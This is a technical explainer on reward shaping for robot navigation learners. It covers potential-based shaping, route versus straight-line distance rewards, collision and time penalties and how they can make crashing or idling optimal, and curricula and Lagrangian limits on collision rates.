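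The correction can itself cause problems during training. Müller and Kudenko trained a learner on a grid where every step had a reward of −1 and γ was 0.95. With a table that starts at zero, their method for matching the potential to the starting values lowers every potential by 20. This adds 1 to the reward for each ordinary step, which cancels the penalty. It also gives a reward of about 20 for any ending, including running out of time in the middle of the grid. Some runs learned the route very quickly, but others got stuck moving in and out of a cell where an earlier episode had timed out, and did not converge within 250,000 steps. The optimum was still correct, but the learner couldn't tell from the cell alone how much time was left, so it attributed the reward for timing out to the cell.

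### Being paid to stand still

If the potential Φ is minus the distance to the goal, the delivery robot earns a small reward for staying in place. In its starting corner, where Φ is −10, a move into the wall leaves it where it is and earns 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1. The time penalty of 0.01 in the pedestrian reward would only reduce this to 0.09.

This doesn't affect the optimal policy. A robot that stands in the corner forever collects 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 from shaping, the same as under every other policy. But if the learner's value table starts at zero, a wasted move that earns 0.1 gets a higher estimate than any untried move, so the learner repeats it.

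Shaping rewards separate good moves from bad ones less clearly when a robot takes small steps. Ten metres from the goal, a robot that moves 5 centimetres per step earns a positive reward whether it approaches (0.15), stands still (0.10) or backs away (0.05). Adding a constant to make the potential positive causes the reverse problem, where progress is penalised. If the potential is 10 minus the distance, the same robot loses 0.04 for each 5 centimetres of progress when it is a metre from the goal. Müller and Kudenko show that any potential that varies continuously has one of these faults for small enough changes.

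Their remedy is a potential that grows exponentially as the robot makes progress. The smallest change that produces a reward of the right sign is then the same however high the potential already is. Shifting the whole potential by a constant offsets the starting Q-values and any task reward given at every step. On a grid where only the goal carried a reward, they tried three starting Q-values with several shifts, and the learner found the best route within 250,000 steps only when the shift matched the starting Q-value.

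Robot engineers often take a shortcut and set γ to 1 in the shaping term while still discounting the return. Standing still then earns nothing and approach and retreat cancel out exactly, step for step. But this gives up the guarantee, as the following identity makes clear:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = (γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)) + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The first part on the right is harmless. The second is an ordinary closeness reward with a small weight. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal and γ = 0.99, the second part deducts 0.01 points at every step for each metre between the robot and the goal. For a robot that only has to arrive, this mostly encourages it to hurry, but with a positive potential the second part would be a small reward for loitering.

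### A faithful copy of a bad reward

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies of the task reward, even when they are wrong. When the designer deducted 1.2 for every step beside shelving and kept the pedestrian reward's own progress term, standing in the corner scored 1.4 points more than the delivery. If the designer replaces that term with a potential of minus half the distance, set to zero at the time limit, the delivery has a return of −2.0 and standing still has a return of 4.2, which widens the gap to 6.2.

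The gap grows because the hand-written progress term rewarded the robot for moving but not for standing still, which offset some of the mistaken shelving penalty. The potential adds 5 to both policies, so it offsets none of the mistake. A robot that used to work may therefore stop working when its designer switches to potentials, even though the shaping does exactly what the theorem guarantees.

### Turning advice into a potential

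Designers often find it easier to suggest rewards for particular moves, such as a point for going right or down, than to rate every state. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) proposed converting such advice into a potential automatically. While the robot learns the task, it also learns a second table, Φ(s, a), in which the advice counts as a cost. Once that table converges, Φ(s, a) = −A + γΦ(s′, a′), where A is the advice for the move. The shaping reward, γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), then equals A. The researchers claimed that the optimal policy would not change if the second table started at zero.

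Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found an error in the proof. A potential that depends on the action no longer lowers the values of all actions in a state equally, so the learner has to add the potential back before choosing an action. The 2015 method added back the potential's starting value, which was zero, instead of its current value.

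They demonstrated the failure on a grid of four cells, where the learner received a point for reaching the goal and bad advice rewarded it for moving away. Over 50 runs, the original method did not converge to the best route, and more exploration didn't help. The corrected version did converge, but with good advice it learned more slowly than a learner with no advice. They attribute the slowdown to steady positive advice, which keeps lowering the potential, so that adding back its latest value discourages the advised moves more than the earlier shaping had encouraged them.

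Their alternative keeps advice out of the reward. The learner adds a bonus for advised actions only when it chooses what to do, and the bonus fades to zero over a set number of episodes. With this method, the learner found the best route under bad advice and learned faster under good advice. However, the best fading speed depends on whether the advice is good, and a designer who needs protection from bad advice probably doesn't know that. On the small grid, the best setting removed bad advice after 5 episodes and good advice after 50.

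Conversion can work for particular kinds of reward. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) converts curiosity rewards, which encourage a learner to explore, into a potential-based form. In two small simulated environments, this stopped the learner from settling on a suboptimal policy. A potential may also change during training without breaking the guarantee, provided each shaping reward uses each state's potential at the time the robot reached that state. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to keep improving its potential as the robot learns.

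### Comparisons with direct shaping

The usual alternative in robotics is direct shaping, which adds Φ(s) itself to the reward at every step instead of its change. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, compared the two on a simulated humanoid that had to run at a commanded speed and turning rate. They first tuned a baseline reward, mostly for following the commands, then held it fixed and added three terms in either direct or potential-based form. These terms rewarded staying upright, keeping the body 0.60 metres high and keeping the legs symmetrical. They trained each version, and the baseline alone, ten times and scored all of them on the baseline reward.

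All three versions ended with similar scores, though the potential-based version learned slightly faster and scored marginally higher. They differed more in consistency. The variance between the ten runs was 0.946 with potential-based terms, 1.905 with direct terms and 2.025 with the baseline alone. Jeon and colleagues also varied the weight of each added term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. The potential-based terms tolerated this far better, while heavily weighted direct terms led the robot to sacrifice the running task.

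Much of that tolerance comes from how little the potential-based term can add to the return. At γ = 0.99, it adds at most 1, or 10 at ten times the weight. The direct term for staying upright adds up to 5 per step, or a discounted total of 500 over an endless run, compared with 1,500 for following the commands perfectly. At ten times the weight, that total rises to 5,000, more than three times the reward for the task itself.

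Potential-based terms still changed how the robot ran. With the baseline alone, it tended to run with its legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected this. The theorem allows such changes because it applies to the best policy, which may not be the one the learner reaches.

*Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on a task closer to path planning. The simulated robots are models of magnetic particles for use in blood vessels, and they receive 1 for reaching a target and −1 for leaving the channel. Direct shaping subtracts the remaining distance at every step, while the potential-based version adds the reduction in distance. Sun and colleagues tuned each form separately, then trained with weights from a tenth to ten times the tuned value and on open maps of several sizes, repeating each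 setting ten times.

Without shaping, training rarely converged within 500 updates, and the policy was usable only on the smallest map. The potential-based version converged quickly at every weight and on every map. Direct shaping became less stable as the maps grew, and on the 32-by-32 map it learned more slowly than no shaping at all, although it reached a similar success rate. Sun and colleagues point out that a deduction for being 10 units away is the same whether the robot has just come from 12 or from 8, so it doesn't show whether the last move brought the robot closer.

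Neither study tested the form that Ng, Harada and Russell proved safe, because both set γ to 1 in the shaping term. Sun and colleagues use the same progress term as the pedestrian reward, but call it potential-based shaping. Their results are good evidence that rewarding progress works better than penalizing distance, but they don't show that the guarantee makes any difference.

### Why direct shaping remains common

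Jeon and colleagues recommend potential-based terms where possible, but note that most successful robot learning has used direct terms. One reason is that the exact form can be hard to train with. They dropped the discount after finding that it could make learning unstable. In *RECREG* (2026), a potential built from an automaton left one learner with a suboptimal policy and another earning no task reward. Much of the evidence for faster learning comes from grids and other simple problems, and on the humanoid the gain was small.

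Direct terms are also simpler to write because they need only the current state or action, whereas a potential requires the previous state as well and correct handling of every way an episode can end. A potential over positions also can't express penalties on effort or abrupt commands, since these depend on what the robot does as well as where it is.

Designers also add many terms specifically to change the robot's behaviour, and for these a guarantee that behaviour won't change is no advantage. Sun and colleagues kept their terms for smooth steering and distance from walls in direct form. Across four test scenes, these terms made steering about 34% smoother and increased clearance by 2.1% to 2.5%. Converting such a term to potential-based form may weaken its intended effect. With the direct height term, the humanoid ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the 0.60 requested,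 while with the potential-based version it averaged 0.639.

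## Distance rewards that trap the robot behind obstacles

The distances used so far ignore obstacles between the robot and its goal. This does no harm in an open room, where a step that reduces the straight-line distance to the goal also shortens the remaining route. But if a wall is in the way, the robot may have to move away from the goal to reach it, and a reward based on straight-line distance penalizes those steps. Depending on its form, such a reward can make staying behind the wall the best policy, or leave the best policy unchanged but make it very hard to find.

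### A dock behind a wall

Suppose the delivery robot stands in the cell next to the dock, with a thin wall between them. The way round takes 11 steps: five along the wall, one past its end and five back on the other side. The robot's distance from the dock in cells, ignoring the wall, is 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 after each successive step.

Suppose first that the reward at each step is minus this distance, and that the episode ends on arrival. A robot that stays put receives −1 per step forever, for a return of −1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 this is −10, while going round has a return of about −23, so staying is optimal. At γ = 0.99 staying has a return of −100 and going round about −34, so going round is optimal. The two returns are equal at a γ of about 0.967.

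Raising γ to 0.99 gets the robot round this wall but not every wall. If the wall were ten cells long instead of five, the total penalty for going round would be about 110, and staying would again be better. A time limit of 40 steps or fewer also makes staying better at the original wall, because it limits the penalty for staying. An arrival bonus can also get the robot round the original wall, but at γ = 0.9 it has to exceed 38.

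Suppose the robot instead earns 10 for reaching the goal, plus a potential-based shaping reward, where the potential is minus the distance to the goal. By the invariance theorem, shaping adds the same amount to the return of both policies, here 1 point. At γ = 0.9, staying has a return of 1 and going round the obstacle has a return of 4.5, so the best policy is to go round.

A learner may still never discover this. The five steps along the wall earn −0.8, −0.7, −0.6, −0.5 and −0.4, while each push against the wall earns 0.1. The robot's experience near its starting cell therefore favours staying there until it happens to get round the wall and reach the dock. A robot moving at random makes the right 11 moves in a row about once in four million attempts, although it may also reach the dock by a longer route.

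So at γ = 0.9, only the first reward is wrong, though the second is still hard to learn from. It is worth comparing the returns for staying and going round even with a progress term, because many designers leave the discount out of that term. In this example, leaving it out means the detour lowers the return by 1.3 points at γ = 0.9, so the robot should go round only if the reward for arriving is more than 3.8.

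### Mazes that defeated a correct reward

In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) tested a distance reward that was hard to learn from but correctly specified. The learner was rewarded only at the end of an episode, when it received 1 if it had reached the goal and otherwise minus its remaining straight-line distance to the goal. A failed attempt therefore always scored less than a success, and waiting near the goal earned nothing extra.

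In one test, a simulated point had to cross a 10-by-10 maze with exactly one route between any two squares. Its inputs included its own coordinates and those of the goal, but not the positions of the walls. The point learned to head for a corridor at the top of the maze, where the straight-line distance to the goal was low, and never reached the goal in any of five training runs. A simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped corridor also failed every time.

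Trott and colleagues' remedy, called Sibling Rivalry, uses pairs of attempts to find out where the learner is getting stuck:

1. The learner runs its current policy twice with the same start and goal, and records where each attempt stopped.
2. An attempt that reached the goal earns 1. Any other attempt earns minus its distance from the goal, plus its distance from the place where the other attempt stopped, up to a maximum of zero.
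3. The learner discards the attempt that stopped closer to the goal, unless it reached the goal or the two stopped within a set distance of each other.
4. The learner updates its policy using the remaining attempts, then runs new pairs.

In the wall example, if both attempts stay in the starting cell, each earns −1. If the first stays and the second gets past the end of the wall, stopping five cells from the dock and six from the first, the second earns 0, the most a failed attempt can earn. Under the original reward it would have earned −5. The first would also earn 0, but the learner discards it as long as the set distance is less than six cells, so the update favours going round the wall.

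Once the policy succeeds on most attempts, a failed attempt's partner has usually stopped at the goal. The two distances then cancel, leaving a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

With this method, the learner found the goal in all five runs in both mazes. With a curiosity bonus, which rewards the learner for reaching situations it predicts badly, it found the goal in two of five runs in the U-shaped corridor. With another method, which treats each failed attempt as if the place it ended had been the goal, the learner found the actual goal in one run in the point maze and three in the corridor.

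Sibling Rivalry doesn't need a map, but the distance in step 3 needs tuning. When it was too large, the point went back to the top corridor, and when it was too small, the point explored but made little progress towards the goal. In separate tests on U-shaped mazes, the range of workable values shrank as the mazes got longer.

### Measuring distance along the route

If a map is available, the designer can replace straight-line distance with the length of the shortest route around the obstacles. Dijkstra's algorithm calculates this length for every cell by working outwards from the goal. The robot behind the wall is then 11 steps from the dock instead of 1, and each step of the detour reduces that distance.

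The table compares four distance rewards on the detour, without discounting or an arrival bonus. The third is given only when the robot gets closer to the goal than it has been at any earlier point in the episode.

| Reward | Standing still, per step | Five steps along the wall | Next five steps | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the straight-line distance | −1 | −2 to −6 | −5 to −1 | 0 |
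| Change in straight-line distance | 0 | −1 each | +1 each | +1 |
| New closest straight-line distance | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Change in route length | 0 | +1 each | +1 each | +1 |

In *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) compared straight-line and route distance in the reward for a simulated drone. They tested each version in eight unfamiliar scenes, with 50 flights per scene at each speed. Replacing straight-line distance with route distance raised the success rate from 51.75% to 62.25% at 3 metres per second, from 35% to 67.75% at 5 metres per second, and from 0% to 43.75% at 9 metres per second. The drone needed a map only in training, to calculate the reward. In the tests it flew using its depth camera and other onboard measurements.

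Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to escaping traps such as U-shaped obstacles. But their success rates don't separate drones that got stuck from drones that crashed, so some of the gain may have come from routes that were easier to fly.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* gives a cleaner comparison, using exact potential-based shaping and changing only the distance. The learner had to cross a 9-by-9 grid divided by a line of lava with one gap, and it could see only a small patch of cells around it. Stepping into the lava ended the episode. Without shaping, the learner mainly struggled to find the gap. In 88% of the episodes that ran out of time, it never crossed the line.

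With a 7-by-7-cell view, the final success rate was 76% without shaping, 61% with straight-line distance and 93% with route distance, averaged over ten training runs each. Learning was also faster with route distance than with either alternative, while straight-line distance made no detectable difference compared with no shaping. Results were similar with a 5-by-5 view.

Shaping also made the learner enter the lava more often early in training. Because the potential must be zero wherever an episode ends, a learner halfway to the goal received about 0.5 for stepping into the lava, but at most about 0.12 for a step towards the goal. Entering the lava was never the best policy, but the learner had to learn this during training. In the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 22.5% of episodes ended in lava without shaping, 28.9% with route distance and 53.3% with straight-line distance.

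Route distance did worse when a plain wall replaced the lava and the view was 5 by 5. Three of the ten runs never learned the task and moved in loops until time ran out, while all ten runs without shaping learned it. Shifting the potential by a constant removed the small reward for standing still, but two of ten runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

Rewards based on route distance also do little to stop a robot from moving back and forth. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Think before Go*, start from a reward for the change in route length, minus 0.01 per step. Stepping forward and back therefore reduces the total reward by only 0.02. They observe that this leaves a robot prone to short-range oscillation and backtracking, and add penalties for every metre travelled and for returning to places it has just left.

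These penalties need a small weight. At a weight of 1, the penalty for distance travelled would cancel the progress reward even on the shortest route. They can also discourage useful backtracking, since a robot that enters a dead end is penalized for the distance it travels to get out.

### When the map is incomplete or wrong

A designer who uses route distance assumes that the map is right and that the robot can follow the route. If the map shows a gap too narrow for the robot, the reward will lead the robot into the gap and penalize it for leaving, just as straight-line distance does behind a wall. Planners usually guard against this by enlarging the obstacles on the map to allow for the robot's width. Route length on a grid may also not account for how tightly a vehicle can turn.

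In *ScanDreamer*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) calculate route length on a map that a drone builds as it flies. The drone treats unseen space as free, so its estimated route may at first lead straight through a wall. When the drone detects the wall, the estimated length jumps and the reward falls correspondingly. For the delivery robot, the estimate would rise from 1 step to 11, so the robot would lose 10 points and then earn 11 by going round. A drone that flies into a dead end and back out earns no net reward.

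This removes the need for a map in advance but makes the reward depend on what the drone has seen. A drone that runs out of time scores better if it never noticed the wall, because its final estimate of the distance is then shorter. In simulation the drone reached its goal in 96.3% of flights, compared with 59.6% for AirDreamer, an earlier system that rewarded straight-line progress. The difference can't be attributed to the reward alone, because Gao and colleagues also gave the drone a memory of the map and penalized it for flying where its camera wasn't pointing.

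A map can improve a reward even when it isn't used to compute a route. *On Reward Shaping for Mobile Robot Navigation* (Botteghi, Sirmacek and colleagues, 2020) kept a penalty based on straight-line distance and added one for being close to obstacles on a map that the robot built during training. The second penalty grew as the map became more certain. The success rate rose from 68% to 93% in the training environment. In two unfamiliar environments, where the robot used no map, it rose from 61% to 84% and from 31% to 76%.

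This is good evidence that the map penalty teaches a robot to keep its distance from obstacles, but little evidence that it helps with pockets. In the most cluttered environment, the robot trained without the penalty often crashed after only a few moves. The penalty may push a robot away from a wall, but it doesn't indicate which way to go around it. The reward also no longer depends only on the robot's state, since the same position can earn different amounts as the map improves, and the policy doesn't receive the map that would explain the change.

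### Checkpoints from a classical planner

A designer can have a classical planner find one route and reward the robot for reaching checkpoints along it, which avoids calculating route length everywhere. Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky (2025) did this for a simulated street robot on maps 200 metres across in *Hybrid Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation*. At the start of each episode, the planner finds the shortest route around the mapped obstacles and places a checkpoint every 15 metres. The robot earns a reward of 0.3 the first time it comes within 5 metres of each checkpoint. It earns 3 for reaching the goal, plus up to 1 for speed.

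They trained the robot with and without the checkpoint reward and tested each version on the same 1,000 episodes. The reward raised the success rate from 0.615 to 0.836. The collision rate barely changed, from 0.130 to 0.123, so almost all the improvement came from a drop in runs where the robot neither crashed nor reached the goal, from about 25% to 4%.

Both versions received the positions of the next two checkpoints as inputs, so the improvement came from the reward rather than from extra information. The version without the reward did slightly worse than an earlier system with no checkpoints, which succeeded in 64.9% of episodes. Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky report only one trained policy for each version, but the difference is large.

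The robot collects each checkpoint reward only once, but goals were at least 150 metres away, so a complete route had about ten checkpoints or more. Together, their rewards were worth about as much as the arrival bonus. A robot that collects most of them and then crashes may therefore score well, and the designer has to account for this when setting the arrival bonus and collision penalty.

How useful a checkpoint is depends on the planned route. If someone leaves a pallet across an aisle after the route is planned, the next checkpoint may lie just behind the pallet, like the dock behind the wall. If the robot is rewarded only once for each checkpoint, it loses at most the 0.3 for the checkpoint it misses by going another way. If the designer instead rewarded closeness to the next checkpoint, the robot could gain by waiting at the pallet.

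The robot's inputs can mislead it too. In Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky's system, the network receives the two checkpoints after the last one visited, so if a checkpoint is blocked, the network keeps receiving it until the robot reaches a later one. They criticise an earlier system for relying on a fixed route that obstacles can block, but their own planner also runs only once per episode, and they leave replanning to future work. Replanning when the way is blocked would move the checkpoints, but it would also take more computation and make the reward change with the plan. Sampling-based planners, which build routes from randomly chosen positions, can supply checkpoints in the same way, including for tasks written in temporal logic.

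### Finding a way out without a map

A designer without a map can at least stop penalizing the robot for moving away. Liang and colleagues do this by rewarding the robot only when its straight-line distance to the current goal is the shortest so far. A robot with this reward earns nothing on the way round the wall until the eleventh step, when it reaches the dock, so for most of the detour the reward is as sparse as one given only for arrival.

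The robot therefore needs another incentive to look for the way around. Liang and colleagues penalize it for revisiting ground, so staying in the pocket lowers its reward more and more. This requires a record of where the robot has been but no knowledge of the walls.

An exploration penalty can also push the robot away from the right route. When a robot receives a new goal during a run, the shortest way there may lead back through familiar corridors, which the penalty would discourage. Liang and colleagues, who study this setting, keep a separate record of visits for each goal, so that ground covered on the way to an earlier goal carries no penalty. A robot that has to back out of a dead end while pursuing the same goal is still penalized.

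Rewarding exploration has a similar drawback. For comparison with Sibling Rivalry, Trott and colleagues tried a bonus for the number of different regions the learner visited in an episode. The bonus helped the learner discover the goal, sometimes with slightly less training, but the learner solved the mazes less consistently. A learner can earn the bonus by visiting many regions, even if it never reaches the goal.

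*Navigation in a Three-Dimensional Urban Flow using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a more local remedy for a drone flying among buildings. The drone earns a reward for getting closer to the target and a small bonus for turning when something blocks the way ahead. The bonus requires only a view of nearby obstacles. It may help the drone turn away from a wall, but it doesn't show which way leads around the wall. The drone could also collect the bonus repeatedly by turning back and forth in front of the wall, unless the penalty for each step outweighs the bonus.

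## Collision penalties, time penalties and how episodes end

Designers often deduct a little reward at every step so that a robot won't dawdle. Liang and colleagues, for example, use a constant time penalty to discourage standing still and moving back and forth. But the robot stops losing reward when the episode ends, and either a crash or an arrival can end it. Whether the robot gets the most reward by arriving, crashing or staying where it is depends on the relative sizes of the time penalty, the collision penalty and the arrival bonus.

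### Crashing to end the episode sooner

Suppose the delivery robot works in a larger storeroom, 30 steps from its dock. Every step subtracts 1 from the return, arriving adds 10, and a collision subtracts 10 and ends the episode. Without discounting, driving to the dock has a return of −20. Driving into a shelf on the first step has a return of −11, so the best policy is to crash.

In general, let c be the cost of a step, B the arrival bonus and C the collision penalty. A robot that needs n more steps to arrive does better to crash on its next step if

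c(n − 1) > B + C

With these weights, crashing has a higher return than arriving whenever the dock is more than 21 steps away. On a 15-step route, arriving has a return of −5 and crashing has a return of −11, so a designer who tests only short routes would miss the problem. Discounting can also hide it. At γ = 0.9, the step penalties can never add up to more than 10, and the 30-step trip has a return of about −9, which is better than crashing. At γ = 0.99, the same trip has a return of about −19, which is worse than crashing.

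Even if arriving has the highest return, a learner that hasn't found the dock yet can only compare crashing with running out of time. With a limit of 200 steps, running out of time gives a return of −200, so crashing looks better unless the collision penalty exceeds 199. The pedestrian reward avoids this problem because its time penalty adds up to at most 1.8 over 180 steps, while the collision penalty is 5. *RAVEN* (2026), a navigation system for humanoid robots, has a far wider margin. It deducts 5 per step and 50,000 for a fall, so a fall would have to save 10,000 steps to be worthwhile.

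Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars. At each step the arm lost 0.05 plus its distance from the goal in metres. It earned 5 for reaching the goal and lost 0.2 for a collision. In preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, training on this reward collapsed until every episode ended in a collision, apparently because colliding early lost the arm less than continuing to take step penalties.

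This is probably because the weights penalise hovering more than colliding. Thirty centimetres from the goal, the arm loses 0.35 per step, or 35 over the full 100 steps, while colliding at once loses about 0.55. Reaching the goal in ten steps or so would have scored higher than either, so the learner was probably stuck in a local optimum. Hao responded by letting the episode continue after a collision and deducting 0.2 for every step the arm spent inside a pillar.

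Freitag and colleagues used a different remedy for their mobile robot. They scaled each driving-style term from −1 to 1, instead of from −1 to 0, to discourage the policy from learning to crash immediately. If no term can rise above zero, the robot loses reward at almost every step. A 100-step trip that lost 0.2 per step would lose 20 in total, twice the arrival bonus, and this robot had no collision penalty. With terms that can reach 1, a robot that drives well gains reward at each step, and crashing ends those gains.

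However, positive rewards per step can encourage loitering. When Freitag and colleagues gave the driving-style terms a weight of one half, these terms could total as much as 0.75 per step, so 14 steps of perfect driving earned more than the 10 points for arriving.

### Refusing to move

A much larger collision penalty removes the incentive to crash, but it worsens the problem mentioned earlier, in which a learner that mostly crashes learns not to move.

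Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025) produced this failure deliberately in *Trajectory First*. A simulated robot arm had to press a button set in a box. It earned reward for pressing the button and lost reward for touching any other part of the box, with larger deductions for harder contact. Braun and colleagues sharply raised the collision penalty and trained the arm with Domino, an existing method that learns several different policies for the same task. The policies avoided the box altogether and earned returns near zero.

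Their own method did better with the same reward. It first searches for whole movements that score well, without training a policy, and keeps the best quarter of them. It then trains the policies on equal parts of those movements and fresh experience. All of the resulting policies pressed the button, with much higher returns than Domino's. Better policies therefore existed under the raised penalty, but Domino had got stuck before finding one. If even a skilled arm sometimes touched the box, a still larger penalty could make avoiding it optimal.

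*Embodied Visual Navigation with Automatic Curriculum Learning in Real Environments* (2020) reports the same problem in a navigation robot, which learned to spin in place to avoid collision penalties, a behavior that was difficult to unlearn. A bonus for reaching positions away from all those already visited in the episode prevented the spinning.

Robots among pedestrians have a similar difficulty, called the freezing robot problem. *L2B* (2020) describes how, in a dense enough crowd, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or takes needless detours. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) warn in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* that large collision penalties can encourage freezing. They added a potential-based reward for keeping a suitable distance from people, and scaled it down in dense crowds so that it would not outweigh the goal.

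They trained their robot with 11 to 16 simulated pedestrians in an area three metres square and tested it with up to 21. The robot was nearly stationary in less than 1% of time steps. With 21 pedestrians, it reached its goal without a collision in 86.4% of episodes, compared with 79.6% without the added reward. ORCA, a standard collision-avoidance method that calculates safe velocities geometrically, succeeded in 74.8% of episodes. It also froze much more often, even though it received every pedestrian's exact position and velocity.

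ORCA doesn't learn from a reward, so a collision penalty can't explain its freezing. In a dense crowd there may be no velocity that it can prove safe. The experiment didn't vary the collision penalty, so it doesn't show how much a larger one would make a learned policy freeze. Evidence on that point is mostly informal. *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) reports tuning the safety zones around the robot and its handler by trial and error, with smaller values leading to dangerous policies and larger ones to "skittish" policies.

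### The risk that the weights imply

The choice between moving and staying still can be expressed as a probability. Suppose a robot that sets out arrives with probability p and otherwise crashes. Let G be the return of each outcome. Setting out and standing still have the same average return when

G(idle) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

Solving for p gives

p = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

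In the original storeroom, under the pedestrian reward, a delivery has a return of 9.25, standing still −0.84 and a crash on the first step −5. So p is 4.16/14.25, or 0.29. This is the earlier figure of about three trips in ten for a robot still learning, but the same threshold applies to the finished robot. Few owners would prefer a robot that crashed on two trips out of three to one that never moved, but it would score higher under this reward.

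The threshold is lower still if crashes happen late in the trip, because the robot keeps the reward for its progress. A robot that drives nine steps and crashes on the tenth has a return of about −0.3. That is better than standing still, so a robot maximising this reward would set out even if every trip ended that way.

A designer can quickly check other rewards by ignoring progress and discounting. If standing still earns nothing, p is then C/(B + C). In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues give their robot +10 for arriving and −10 for a collision, so p is 1/2. The sidewalk reward uses +2000 and −200, so p is 1/11. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Mobile Robots with Reinforcement Learning*, the robot earns 30 for arriving and loses 30 for either colliding or running out of time. Considering only these rewards, p is 0, because standing still until time runs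 out is no better than crashing. The review of self-driving rewards mentioned earlier applies the same calculation to published reward functions.

A designer can also start from an acceptable risk and work out the penalty:

C = (p·G(success) − G(idle)) / (1 − p)

If the delivery robot should stay put unless it can complete 99% of its trips, the collision penalty has to be about 1,000 instead of 5. For 99.9%, it has to be about 10,000.

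Suppose someone is crossing in front of the robot as it starts. Waiting one step lowers the return by about 0.10 because it delays everything that follows. Under the pedestrian reward, going ahead has the higher return if the chance of a collision is below 0.7%, or about one in 140. With a penalty of 1,000, the chance has to be below about one in 10,000.

### Why a larger penalty may leave no margin

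A collision penalty applies only on contact, so a robot loses no reward by passing a millimetre from an obstacle. A time penalty favours the shortest path. If the robot can control its movements exactly, the path with the highest reward therefore runs close to the obstacle, however large the collision penalty is.

Hao tested this with the robot arm, after changing the setup so that collisions no longer ended the episode. The arm didn't observe the pillars and had to learn their positions from the reward. Hao trained it with pillars 3 centimetres in radius and then tested it with thicker ones. One version added a penalty that began 8 centimetres from each pillar and grew as the arm came closer.

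| Reward | Clearance from trained pillars | Safe success, 3 cm radius | Safe success, 5.5 cm radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty of 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 9.5% |
| Collision penalty of 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 8.8% |
| Collision penalty of 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 18.0% |
| Collision penalty of 0.2 plus closeness penalty | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 89.4% |

Raising the collision penalty 25-fold made almost no difference to clearance. A 50-fold increase helped somewhat, but only two of its ten training runs kept a safe success rate above 50% with the thickest pillars, while all 30 runs with the closeness penalty did. The closeness penalty isn't potential-based, and Hao chose it because it changes the best policy. It made paths about 19% longer, and late in training the arm reached its goal slightly less often, in 93.5% of episodes compared with 99.0%.

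### Raising the penalty as the robot improves

No single collision penalty suits all of training. A penalty of 1,000 may be right for the finished delivery robot, but early in training, when the robot crashes on most trips, it would earn far more reward by standing still. A penalty of 5 lets the robot learn at that stage but does little to discourage the last few crashes later on. The formula for C gives the penalty above which standing still is better than attempting a trip. This limit is about 5 when the robot completes 30% of its trips, 11 at 50%, 92 at 90% and 1,000 at 99%.

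One solution is therefore to increase the penalty during training. The designer first chooses the final penalty based on an acceptable risk, then starts training with a small penalty or none. As the measured success rate rises, the designer raises the penalty but keeps it below the current limit. The last part of training uses the full penalty, so the robot finishes by learning from the reward the designer wants.

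*Trajectory Optimization for Unknown Constrained Systems using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) first trains its learner to stay close to a reference path without any collision penalty, then adds a penalty that gradually increases. A drawback is that the network that estimates future returns has to keep adjusting, because the same path is worth less each time the penalty rises. The early stage also involves many collisions, so it is practical mainly in simulation.

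The two-stage curriculum of Freitag and colleagues applies the same idea to whole groups of reward terms:

1. The robot trains only on the task terms, which reward progress and arrival.
2. The program tracks the average task reward. It ends the first stage when this average has levelled off at more than one and a half times what random actions earn.
3. The weight of the driving-style terms then rises steadily from zero to its target, over 200,000 steps in the main experiments.
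4. The program stores the task reward and the style reward separately for every past step. It can then recalculate old rewards with the new weight and keep learning from them.

In Freitag and colleagues' tests on other simulated robots, the exact timing of the switch mattered little as long as the first stage was long enough to learn the task. Switching after 250,000 steps was too early, though still better than training on the full reward from the start. The mobile robot's higher success rate with two stages is evidence for delaying the style terms. It doesn't show what delaying a collision penalty would do, because they left that penalty out of both stages. They had found that it mainly hindered exploration and didn't improve the final policy.

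### Setting a limit on collisions

Designers can also specify the acceptable collision rate directly and let the program find the penalty. This turns the task into a constrained problem, in which the learner maximises the rest of the reward while keeping collisions below a limit. The usual method treats the collision penalty as a variable called a Lagrange multiplier, written λ:

1. The designer sets a limit, such as collisions in at most 1% of episodes.
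2. The learner trains on the ordinary reward minus λ for each collision, with λ starting at zero.
3. After each batch of episodes, the program measures the collision rate, subtracts the limit and multiplies the difference by a step size. It adds the result to λ, but never lets λ fall below zero.
4. Training continues with the new λ, and the cycle repeats.

With a step size of 10 and a collision rate of 40%, λ rises by 3.9 at each update. λ stops changing once the collision rate reaches 1%, and its value is then the penalty the designer would otherwise have had to guess.

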